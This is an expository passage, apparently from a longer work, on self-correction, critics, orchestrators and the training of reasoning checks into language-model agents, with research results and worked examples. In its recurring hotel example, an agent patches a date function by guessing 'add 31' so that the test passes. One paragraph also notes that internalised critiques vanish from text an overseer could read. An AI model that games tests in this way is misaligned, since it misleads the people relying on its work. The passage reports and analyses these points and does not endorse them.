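With up to 12 rounds of this, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. The scaffold stopped the agent and had it reflect if it had repeated an action more than three times with the same response, or had taken more than 30 actions. This rule works much like an alarm in Sloman's sense, and it catches the repetition that ReAct missed. The note about the lamp is management by Beaudoin's test, because it concerns the order of the agent's errands.

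*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives control of the whole search to a conventional program. In the game that Buckner describes, the model has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. It proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4. In separate calls, it rates whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best-rated states and prompts the model for the next steps. GPT-4 solved 74% of games this way, but 45% when the program kept only one state at each step. When GPT-4 instead revised a complete answer up to ten times, it solved only 27%, even with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right. Rating partial solutions may have helped because about 60% of ordinary chains of thought had gone wrong by the end of the first step.

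| Design | Roles the model fills | What ends an attempt or changes its course | Information from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Planner and actor | The model, or a limit on steps | Results of its actions |
| Self-Refine | Writer, critic and reviser | The critic's verdict, or a limit on rounds | None |
| Reflexion | Actor and reflector, sometimes evaluator | The evaluator | Test results, or a signal of success or failure |
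| Tree of Thoughts | Proposer and evaluator | A search program that uses the evaluator's ratings | None |

These scores come from 2022 and 2023 models and are now of historical interest. Current reasoning models are far more capable and often plan, check their work and change approach within one chain of thought, without a separate prompt for each role.

### When a second look makes things worse

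A critic can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly. On a second look, it repairs a fraction *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*

The more accurate a model already is, the fewer errors a critic can fix and the more correct answers it can spoil. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on its first attempt. A critic that fixed half of the errors would still have lowered the score if it spoiled more than about 2.4% of the correct answers.

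Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback, and found that the losses usually outweighed the gains. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on a set of common-sense questions. The wrong options in that set tend to sound relevant, and a request to look for problems may push the model towards one of them. Rewording the request changed the size of the loss but didn't produce a gain.

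Huang and colleagues traced the improvements reported in earlier experiments to three flaws. One was that some scaffolds, including Reflexion on HotpotQA, checked each answer against the correct one and stopped when they matched. This kept the model from changing right answers, so *s* is zero. With the same check, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the mathematics problems. But the check requires knowing the correct answers in advance, in which case a critic is unnecessary.

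A second flaw concerned the number of responses used. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate a question. Three copies that debated for two rounds wrote nine responses in all and scored 83.0%. Taking the most common answer from nine separate attempts scored 88.2%, so the criticism helped less than extra attempts would have.

The remaining flaw affected a task from *Self-Refine*, in which the model had to fit up to 30 given concepts into its text. The feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did, although the model should have had the full instructions from the start. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without any correction, and self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

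### The same mistake under another name

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by showing models the same mistake in two places. In the simplest case, the mistake is answering 3 to "what is 1 + 1?" The model corrects the answer to 2 when the 3 appears in the user's message, but may end its turn without correcting it when the experimenter inserts the 3 at the start of the model's own reply.

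Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | own mistake) / *P*(correct | user's mistake)

For instance, one model reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 46.2% when it was the model's own, a blind spot of 49%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted in their reasoning.

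This is good evidence that a role can affect how a model behaves, because the mistake and the question are identical in both conditions and only the marking of who is speaking differs. Tsui also measured the average change in internal vectors between the two conditions in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. He then used that average to shift a model processing its own mistake towards the state it would be in if the mistake were a user's. The model corrected itself more often, up to a point. Shifting it by a random vector of the same size generally had little effect.

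The practical benefit may be modest, however, because Tsui planted the mistakes. When he instead used errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. A separate critic also isn't always necessary. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This seems to work by a different mechanism, since it barely moved the internal vectors in the direction associated with the speaker's role.

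### What newer models gain

Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, where negative means that they corrected their own mistakes more often than the user's. This leaves less for a separate critic to do. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on several kinds of task, again without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The other rows below come from sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages of the full set of questions.

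| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conditions | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Logical conditions | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Hard reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Expert knowledge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

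On the logical conditions, the second look corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On expert questions, Gemini changed a fifth of its answers from wrong to right or right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a game in which one player gives another a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good.

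So intrinsic self-correction can work in current models, despite the 2023 paper's title, but mainly where the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang's objection about compute still applies, because Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with first answers, not with a majority vote among the same number of attempts.

Strong models may also gain less from self-correction because their remaining errors are harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests that weaker models make more shallow errors, which are easier to catch on review, while a strong model's errors are deeper. An error in how the model interprets the problem will probably recur when the same model acts as critic.

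### Shared tastes and shared errors

A critic may also rate work like its own too highly. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared how language models and people judged answers from several chatbots. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and the researchers thought they had too little data to determine whether the models were biased towards themselves.

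The following year, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, they also favoured it more. The models had to recognise the text from its content or style, so a model may still recognise its own draft after a scaffold moves it into a fresh conversation and removes the label showing who wrote it.

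Using a different model as the critic helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one benchmark, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Suppose a proposer gets 10% of questions wrong and an independent critic misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of the answers are wrong and uncaught. If the critic misses half of the proposer's errors because it shares them, that rises to 5%. The critic's average accuracy could be the same in both cases, so a developer has to test it on the proposer's actual mistakes.

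### What separates the roles

On present evidence, outside feedback does the most to make the critic different from the proposer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found gains with and without outside feedback, but steadier gains with it. Shinn and colleagues tested the parts of Reflexion separately on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 60% with tests but no written reflection. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With both, it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense, because a failed test shows that something is wrong and the model still has to work out what.

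The model wrote the tests in this experiment itself, and only the computer that ran them was independent. On another set of problems, in Python, 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone.

In the hotel example, the agent first added 31 days to negative results. A critic that reads the agent's explanation for this may accept it. A critic with a fresh context that sees only the user's request and the changed function would avoid the explanation, but it might still accept adding 31 as a sensible way to handle the end of a month. Running the function on a stay from 28 February to 2 March in a non-leap year would show the error regardless of the critic's judgment, because the function would return 5 nights instead of 2.

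Different tools and permissions can separate the roles further. A critic that can run the program or consult a calendar has evidence that the proposer may have lacked. One that can report faults but not edit the program can't directly damage a correct repair. Developers can also train a critic on examples of mistakes and corrections, but this changes its weights, making it a different model.

### Does an orchestrator meta-manage?

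An orchestrator directs other calls or agents, so it looks like a better candidate for meta-management than a critic of finished drafts. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, from 2024, the orchestrator is a language model that assigns work to helpers, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The orchestrator keeps a task ledger of known facts, facts to look up, guesses and a plan. After each step, it also records in a progress ledger whether the team has finished, whether it is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, and who should act next.

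Two nested loops use these ledgers. The inner loop updates the progress ledger and gives the next helper its instructions. A counter rises when the team stalls. Once the counter passes a limit, control returns to the outer loop, where the orchestrator reviews what went wrong, revises the task ledger and makes a new plan. When the developers replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that lacked the full ledgers, performance on a benchmark of general assistant tasks fell by 31%.

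The progress ledger contains the sort of high-level description that Sloman wanted from introspection, such as a statement that recent work has not brought the solution any closer. The program then acts on that description. Abandoning an unproductive line of work this way is a simple form of meta-management by Sloman's standard, but mostly management by Beaudoin's, because monitoring progress and replacing a failed plan are part of pursuing the task.

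Fan and Lan describe MIDCA, an older architecture that sets a more demanding standard. Its upper cycle inspects a record of the system's reasoning, diagnoses the failure and changes the method of reasoning. In the hotel repair, replacing "add 31" with "use the date library" would change only the plan. The orchestrator would be changing its method if it detected that all its plans came from guessing a number to pass the test, and then required each new plan to start from how the calendar works.

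A rule that Yao and colleagues added to ReAct comes closer to meta-management than many orchestrators do. The scaffold sampled several chains of thought and counted their answers. If fewer than half gave the most common answer, the scaffold treated the model's knowledge as unreliable and switched to ReAct, which could look things up. This combination scored 64.6% on a set of claims to verify, compared with about 60% for either method alone. The rule monitors the model's reasoning and changes how it reasons, although a vote count gives very little information about what went wrong.

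Anthropic's research system, which the company described in 2025, divides a question among several subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. A lead agent then combines their findings. On the company's internal test, a team of Claude models outscored a single agent by 90.2%, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing benchmark, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens rather than from good management. The lead agent had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked, whereas meta-management in CogAff could redirect processes as they ran.

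Developers can also train the orchestrator. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to decide which tools and larger models to call. They rewarded it for answering correctly, keeping costs low and following the user's preferences among tools. It scored 37.1% on a difficult set of expert questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and cost less to run. Such an orchestrator may call a stronger model after a failed attempt because it has compared the options, or because doing so tended to earn a reward in training. In the second case it would be managing by habit, and its success wouldn't show whether it had any representation of its own reasoning.

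### One agent or two?

Sumers and colleagues ask whether a system with one prompt for proposals and another for evaluation is a single agent or two simpler ones. They suggest using controllability and coupling to decide where an agent's boundaries lie. Controllability mainly separates an agent from its environment, so coupling is the better guide to proposers and critics. The two prompts are parts of one agent if the designer made them for each other and each depends on the other, but if each would be useful on its own, it makes more sense to call them two agents.

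By this criterion, Tree of Thoughts is one agent. Its evaluator rates the numbers left over after a proposed step, and those ratings are of little use to anyone who isn't running the search. Self-Refine is also one agent. Reflexion is less clear. Its notes are written for the actor, but the part that writes and runs tests would be useful to any programmer. The ordinary hotel agent, which proposes and checks repairs in the same text, is one agent. If the hotel instead sent every change to a reviewer that also checked the work of human programmers, there would be two agents.

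The number of models doesn't determine how tightly the roles are coupled. The reviewer could have the same weights as the agent whose work it checks and still be loosely coupled to it, and Reflexion would still be tightly coupled if a different company's model filled each role. Coupling also doesn't measure how independent the critic's judgement is. Two agents with the same weights may share a misunderstanding about dates, while a single agent may discover it by running a good test.

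Meta-management requires some coupling, because the monitor must be able to observe the system's deliberation and change it. Suppose the hotel's reviewer sees only finished changes and can only accept or reject them. It may stop a bad repair from reaching guests' bills, but it can't detect that the agent has spent an hour adjusting the same number, and it can't make the agent stop.

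## What changes when training moves reflection into the model?

The hotel's agent could stop itself without a reviewer if the model checked its own approach while still reasoning. Early agents needed a scaffold such as Reflexion to make them do this, but current reasoning models often do it without one because they learned to in training. Researchers call this shift from scaffold to model internalisation.

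### How rewarding answers produces checking

An early and influential case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a base model, one that had learned to predict text but not to reason at length. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separately marked sections. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

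reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right, and the format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers. Neither depended on how the model reasoned.

The model attempted each question 16 times, and the training method compared the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earned the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

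with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 16 rewards. Suppose four attempts are right, and all 16 use the correct format. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

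This can be enough to produce checking. A few of the 16 attempts may happen to recheck an earlier step. If rechecking catches errors, those attempts will be right more often, so training will make rechecking more common. Backtracking and splitting a problem into subgoals can spread the same way. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so useless habits that accompany right answers can spread too. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much it checks. In the experiments by Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 went through four options three times even though a probe could read its final answer from the start.

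On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought also grew steadily longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length, about four-fifths of the way through training. In one example, while solving the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, the model squared both sides twice and reached an unwieldy fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

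R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential". Its training method has since spread to agents that act over many steps.

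### Did training create these habits or select them?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Guo and colleagues concluded that base models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", but also described self-checking as emerging during training. Researchers have disagreed about how much self-checking base models already did.

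Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied this in 2025 with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They gave two small base models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen improved far more. Before this training, Qwen showed four habits that Llama mostly lacked: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama had apparently lacked the habits rather than the right solutions.

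Yang Yue and colleagues asked a different question that year: could the trained model solve any problems that the base model couldn't? They let both models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. On this view,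 training makes good reasoning more frequent but narrows the range of what a model tries.

This measure can reward guessing because it gives a model many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would get a given problem right at least once about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues also tested coding problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely, and checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result. But the result may not hold for longer or more varied training. In another 2025 paper, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

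Also in 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argued that base models can already reason and that training mostly teaches them when to do it. They found directions in a base model's internal vectors that corresponded to different kinds of reasoning steps, and added them at moments chosen with the help of a reasoning model. This recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models without changing the base model's weights, and required steering only about 12% of the tokens.

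Even if this is right, what training adds isn't trivial. Backtracking is a useful technique even at random moments, but a model that backtracks when its current approach is failing has some control over its own reasoning. Sloman's meta-management consists largely of such control, so training could create something close to meta-management from steps that the base model could already perform.

### Students trained on a scaffold's traces

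Another way to internalise a scaffold is to record what it does and train a model to imitate the records. Gai and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They call the model with a scaffold the teacher, and the model trained on its traces the student. At test time, the student has to write the whole trace itself, without the scaffold.

They began with tiny transformers of about 680,000 parameters, so that they could train many versions from scratch. One task was to write strings of correctly nested brackets. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target, here on a five-by-five grid. One scaffold let the model propose a step, estimated the chance of success before and after it, and sometimes retracted it. Ignoring a small minimum, the probability of retraction was

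1 − (chance after the step) / (chance before it)

so a step that cut the chance from 60% to 30% had a 50% probability of being retracted. The other scaffold ran an A* search and considered only the two moves that the model thought likeliest in each position.

The same-size students fell short of their teachers every time. Students that started from the base model ended up about as accurate as that model, and students trained from scratch on the traces did worse. Twenty times as many traces, longer training and different mixtures of data made little difference. The A* teacher solved 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set weighted towards longer solutions, so its students had a strong teacher to learn from.

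Larger students did better. With the retraction scaffold, the largest ones outperformed their teacher. With A*, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as student size increased, but no student closed it. A simpler scaffold, which deleted the last four brackets after an error and let the model try again, was also easier to learn. On familiar strings, the base model scored 94.7%, the best student 97.0%, and a teacher with a perfect error detector 99.6%. When the four kinds of bracket appeared in unfamiliar proportions, that student scored 67.7%, compared with 65.0% for the base model and 87.3% for the teacher.

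Longer reasoning also helped. In a 20-step arithmetic task, the researchers trained models to write out only some of the steps. When the model wrote 19 steps instead of 18, its accuracy without the scaffold rose sharply to match its accuracy with the scaffold.

The researchers then turned to competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest tree, the model wrote 64 separate solutions, merged them in groups of four into 16 new ones, and repeated this until one remained:

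64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls

This scaffold reached 43.6%, compared with about 31% for the model alone. Students of the same size, writing everything in one continuous text, levelled off at about 36%. They recovered most of the gain from small trees, but their accuracy collapsed when they had to reproduce trees with three rounds of merging. Training more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights helped little, but a 4-billion-parameter student overtook the teacher.

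In that last result, the 4-billion-parameter model could have beaten the smaller model's scaffold without learning to do what the scaffold does, because a model of that size usually starts out better at mathematics. Accuracy also doesn't show how a student model reached its answers, since the models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on searches of the wrong maze became more accurate too.

### A map that is easy to check one street at a time

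Gai and colleagues explain the gap with directed reachability, the problem of whether you can get from one place to another along one-way streets. Suppose the streets are S → A, S → B, A → C, B → D and D → T, and we want to get from S to T. The scaffold uses the model only to check whether a street runs from one place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of places it has reached and another of places it still has to explore from.

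In the first round, the scaffold finds that S leads to A and B. In the second, it finds that A leads to C and B leads to D. In the third, it finds that D leads to T, so the answer is yes. The model never has to consider a whole route, because the scaffold combines its answers. For a map with *N* places, the scaffold needs at most *N*² questions, which is 36 here.

A student model without the scaffold receives the whole map and must answer the larger question itself. With six places, it could check every route in parallel. But if reachability lies outside TC⁰, a student of fixed depth can't answer correctly for maps of every size.

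The theorem also covers students that write a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Chains this short don't help because so few are possible. If each token is one of two symbols and the chain has ten tokens, there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible chains. A circuit can check in parallel whether any of them is valid and ends in "yes". This takes many more gates but adds only two levels of depth, so the short chain doesn't make a longer calculation possible.

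The limit doesn't apply to longer chains, so the theorem doesn't rule out internalisation in reasoning models that write thousands of tokens. It also doesn't directly explain the experiments, since the student models wrote long traces too. A likelier explanation is that a small model can't reliably do both the scaffold's bookkeeping and its own part.

The training method may also have contributed. The students were trained only to imitate finished traces, with no reinforcement learning on their own mistakes. Gai and colleagues defend imitation as a reasonable test because, in theory, it is the best method when the student has enough capacity. But their experiments don't show whether a student of the same size could catch up with training like R1-Zero's.

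### Training with support and testing without it

Other researchers have used a scaffold to help a model during training, then removed some or all of it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied coding agents that fix real software issues. They first found that models fine-tuned under one scaffold often did badly under another. One model resolved 52.6% of issues in the scaffold it had trained with and 44.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It resolved only 8.4% in a third scaffold, OpenCode, which couldn't parse most of the model's tool requests.

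The researchers suspected that much of what the models had learned was one scaffold's way of planning. They recorded 576 successful runs in Claude Code in which a model wrote a plan before changing any code. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on these runs, then tested it with and without a separate planning turn, including in scaffolds not used in training. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

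| Scaffold at test time | Before training, no planning turn | After training, no planning turn | After training, with a planning turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, training version | 42.8 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, newer version | Not reported | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

In the version of Claude Code used for training, the model gained ten points without writing a separate plan. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general planning skill, because it also improved in the other scaffolds. But the gain without a planning turn was only 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent, so much of the improvement may have come from learning how Claude Code works. A training set of ordinary runs without plans would have helped separate the two explanations, but neither of theirs was of this kind. The experiment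 also removed a planning step and changed the scaffold, but never tested the model without a scaffold.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScaffold*, removed more of the support. Their "skills" are short written instructions for a task, including when to check the result and how to recover from errors. During training, a model with 8 billion parameters attempts each task four times without help. The same model then reads the attempts and writes four candidate skills. The scaffold scores each skill by how much it changes the probability of what the model has already done:

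*d* = average log-probability of an attempt with the skill − the same average without it

A skill scores well if it makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. If the best score is positive, the model tries the task four more times with that skill in its prompt. Otherwise it makes those four attempts without a skill. All eight attempts contribute to the training, and the model is given no skills at test time.

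The trained model completed 94.8% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 45.1% of WebShop's shopping tasks, compared with 85.6% and 36.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. By contrast, a rival method that used skills at test time fell from 41.8% to 27.7% on WebShop when the skills were removed.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at training tasks that the model had solved early on with help from skills. Later in training, its success rate on these tasks without skills was 29.6 points higher in ALFWorld and 65.0 points higher in a game about science experiments. This alone is weak evidence of internalisation, because the model had also had more practice by then. A better test was to train the model to write skills but never let it use them while attempting tasks. It then scored 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, so using the skills in training seems to have added about four points on each.

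In Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, the support is a written reflection. The model attempts a task and receives feedback. If it has done badly, it writes down how to improve and tries again. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on both attempts and the reflection. A further step trains it to produce successful second attempts directly from the original task, with the reflection removed from the prompt. If *x* is the task, *y*₂ the second attempt and *r*₂ its reward, this step minimises the average of

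−log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*), whenever *r*₂ > 0

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning that used about the same amount of computation. They also tested a version in which the model saw its first attempt and a general request to do better, but wrote no reflection. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1. In FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The models weren't told the rules of FrozenLake or Sokoban and had to work them out.

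| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reflection | Second attempt but no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Reflection helped in every row, but by very different amounts. In Qwen's Sokoban result, about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning remained without any written reflection. In FrozenLake, the same model did worse without reflection than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a second attempt alone didn't always help.

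### From a written critique to a habit

These methods internalise different things. R1-Zero learned to write its checks in the chain of thought, so it still checks its work when it runs. In Experiential Reinforcement Learning, the final training step teaches the model to produce the corrected attempt without the critique that led to it. If this works perfectly, the model has learned the critique's conclusions and no longer needs the critique itself. The critique also no longer appears in the text that an overseer could read.

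Soar, the cognitive architecture that influenced CoALA, has long had a similar mechanism called chunking. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do, it works the problem out in a subgoal, then stores the result as a new rule that can fire immediately in similar situations. Soar builds the rule from the steps that led to the result, and people can read it, whereas neural network training spreads what is learned across many weights.

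Gai and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues of how a transformer can absorb its own chain of thought. The model had to look at certain digits in a string of zeros and ones and decide whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a model could learn to do this in one forward pass if training gradually removed the written steps. Deliberate working can therefore become a reaction for a problem of this kind, but not for one that needs more serial steps than the network's depth allows.

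### Is an internal critic still a separate layer?

If training replaces a critique step with better first answers, no separate process remains to count as a layer. A model that still writes out its checks is harder to classify. Its checking counts as meta-management if the model keeps track of how its reasoning is going and can change course as a result. The checking and the reasoning can use the same weights, because Sloman's layers are kinds of process and can share machinery.

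By this standard, many internal checks aren't meta-management. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 a second time is still working on the problem. If it writes that its last three approaches all relied on the same assumption, and so tries one that doesn't, it is managing its own reasoning. Either kind of check can follow the word "wait", and a correct answer earns the same reward in both cases.

A model that critiques its own reasoning also has to alternate between reasoning and checking. It can't interrupt a mistaken line of thought until it starts writing a check, and by then its context contains all the arguments for the mistake. A separate monitor could run while the model works, and could start from different information.

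*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) keeps the two roles more distinct while training them in the same weights. As a researcher, its 8-billion-parameter model investigates a question and writes a report. As a critic, the model reads the record of a finished attempt and writes advice for future ones. A judge scores the advice, and the scaffold stores the best of it for later attempts. Training on the advice changes the weights that the researcher uses, so the critic can influence the researcher even when the prompt contains no advice. The critic runs as a separate process after an attempt, so it provides lessons for later attempts rather than monitoring the current one and interrupting it.

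Experimenters could test how separable an internal critic is by planting errors in a model's reasoning and suppressing the internal signals associated with backtracking. If the model still solved ordinary problems but stopped recovering from the planted errors, checking would be a distinct function within the shared network. If both abilities declined together, the case for calling the critic a separate layer would be weaker.

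### Which parts of a scaffold stay useful?

Written guidance seems to become less useful as a model improves. In a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, skills helped on average when the model succeeded in less than half of its attempts without them, but hurt when it usually succeeded. Adding a random skill lowered overall success from 61.8% to 60.1%, while adding the best skill only when its score was positive raised it to 67.6%.

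*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built this pattern into training. Its scaffold adds advice for tasks the model often fails, revises that advice as the failures change, and shortens it once the model succeeds reliably. After training, removing the advice changed the success rate on ALFWorld by less than two points. However, in a smaller experiment with a fixed set of skills and much less training, the model had absorbed only some of the guidance, since restoring the skills at test time raised the success rate from 23.0% to 34.4%.

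A separate planning step can also remain useful after training. In *DCAS*, it raised the score by three points in the scaffold where the model had learned to plan. Part of the benefit may come from giving the model another chance to explore the code before changing it.

The strongest case for keeping a scaffold is that it can organise more work than fits into one chain of thought. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write mathematical proofs. Its scaffold has the model write many proofs, merge them repeatedly and choose between the results. Gai and colleagues report that the scaffold still raised the model's score on a set of Olympiad-level problems from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens.

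Gai and colleagues also tested the same model with a simpler tree of calls. Trees with five to seven calls brought no clear gain. A tree with 40 calls did, but its full trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, and the context window held 262,000. A student model couldn't read such a trace in one piece, let alone learn to write it. The scaffold avoids this problem by giving each call only the proofs it has to merge.

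Scaffolds also supply information that training can't put into the weights in advance. DeepSeek-R1 could check its own reasoning at length, but it couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Even if a model repairing the hotel's program no longer needs a reminder to reconsider after two failed attempts, it still needs a scaffold to open the current files, run the test and return the result.

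## Who decides how long a model should think?

Checking uses tokens and time, whether a scaffold prompts it or the model has learned to do it unprompted, so some mechanism must determine when it stops. Control over the length of reasoning is the clearest candidate for meta-management in a language model agent because it acts on the reasoning itself, but it counts only if it relies on a diagnosis of how the reasoning is going. A fixed limit of 10,000 tokens controls length without any such information. A further test is whether the diagnosis can change the method of reasoning or only its length.

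### What more thinking is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account of when to stop in 1991. As *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) summarises it, a computation is worth doing if its expected contribution to later decisions justifies its cost. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) uses the usual name for the difference, the value of computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

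Take the agent that has to get a parcel to Oslo by Friday. It prefers Swift at £42 to Northway at £30, because Northway would arrive a day late. Suppose it could work through Northway's long list of terms in search of an earlier collection, and the extra tokens and delay would cost 50p. If it has a 2% chance of finding one, the value of doing so is

0.02 × £12 − £0.50 = −£0.26

and it should stop and book Swift. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that customs rules will delay Swift's parcel, and a late parcel would cost the customer £200. The same amount of thought would reveal the problem in time to use a third courier, which costs £18 more than Swift. The value is

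0.05 × (£200 − £18) − £0.50 = £8.60

so the agent should keep thinking, although it is already 95% sure of its choice. Confidence alone therefore can't settle when to stop. The stakes matter too, and so does the chance that thinking will change the choice. Adding up the prices a third time is worth nothing if the parcel will go with Swift anyway.

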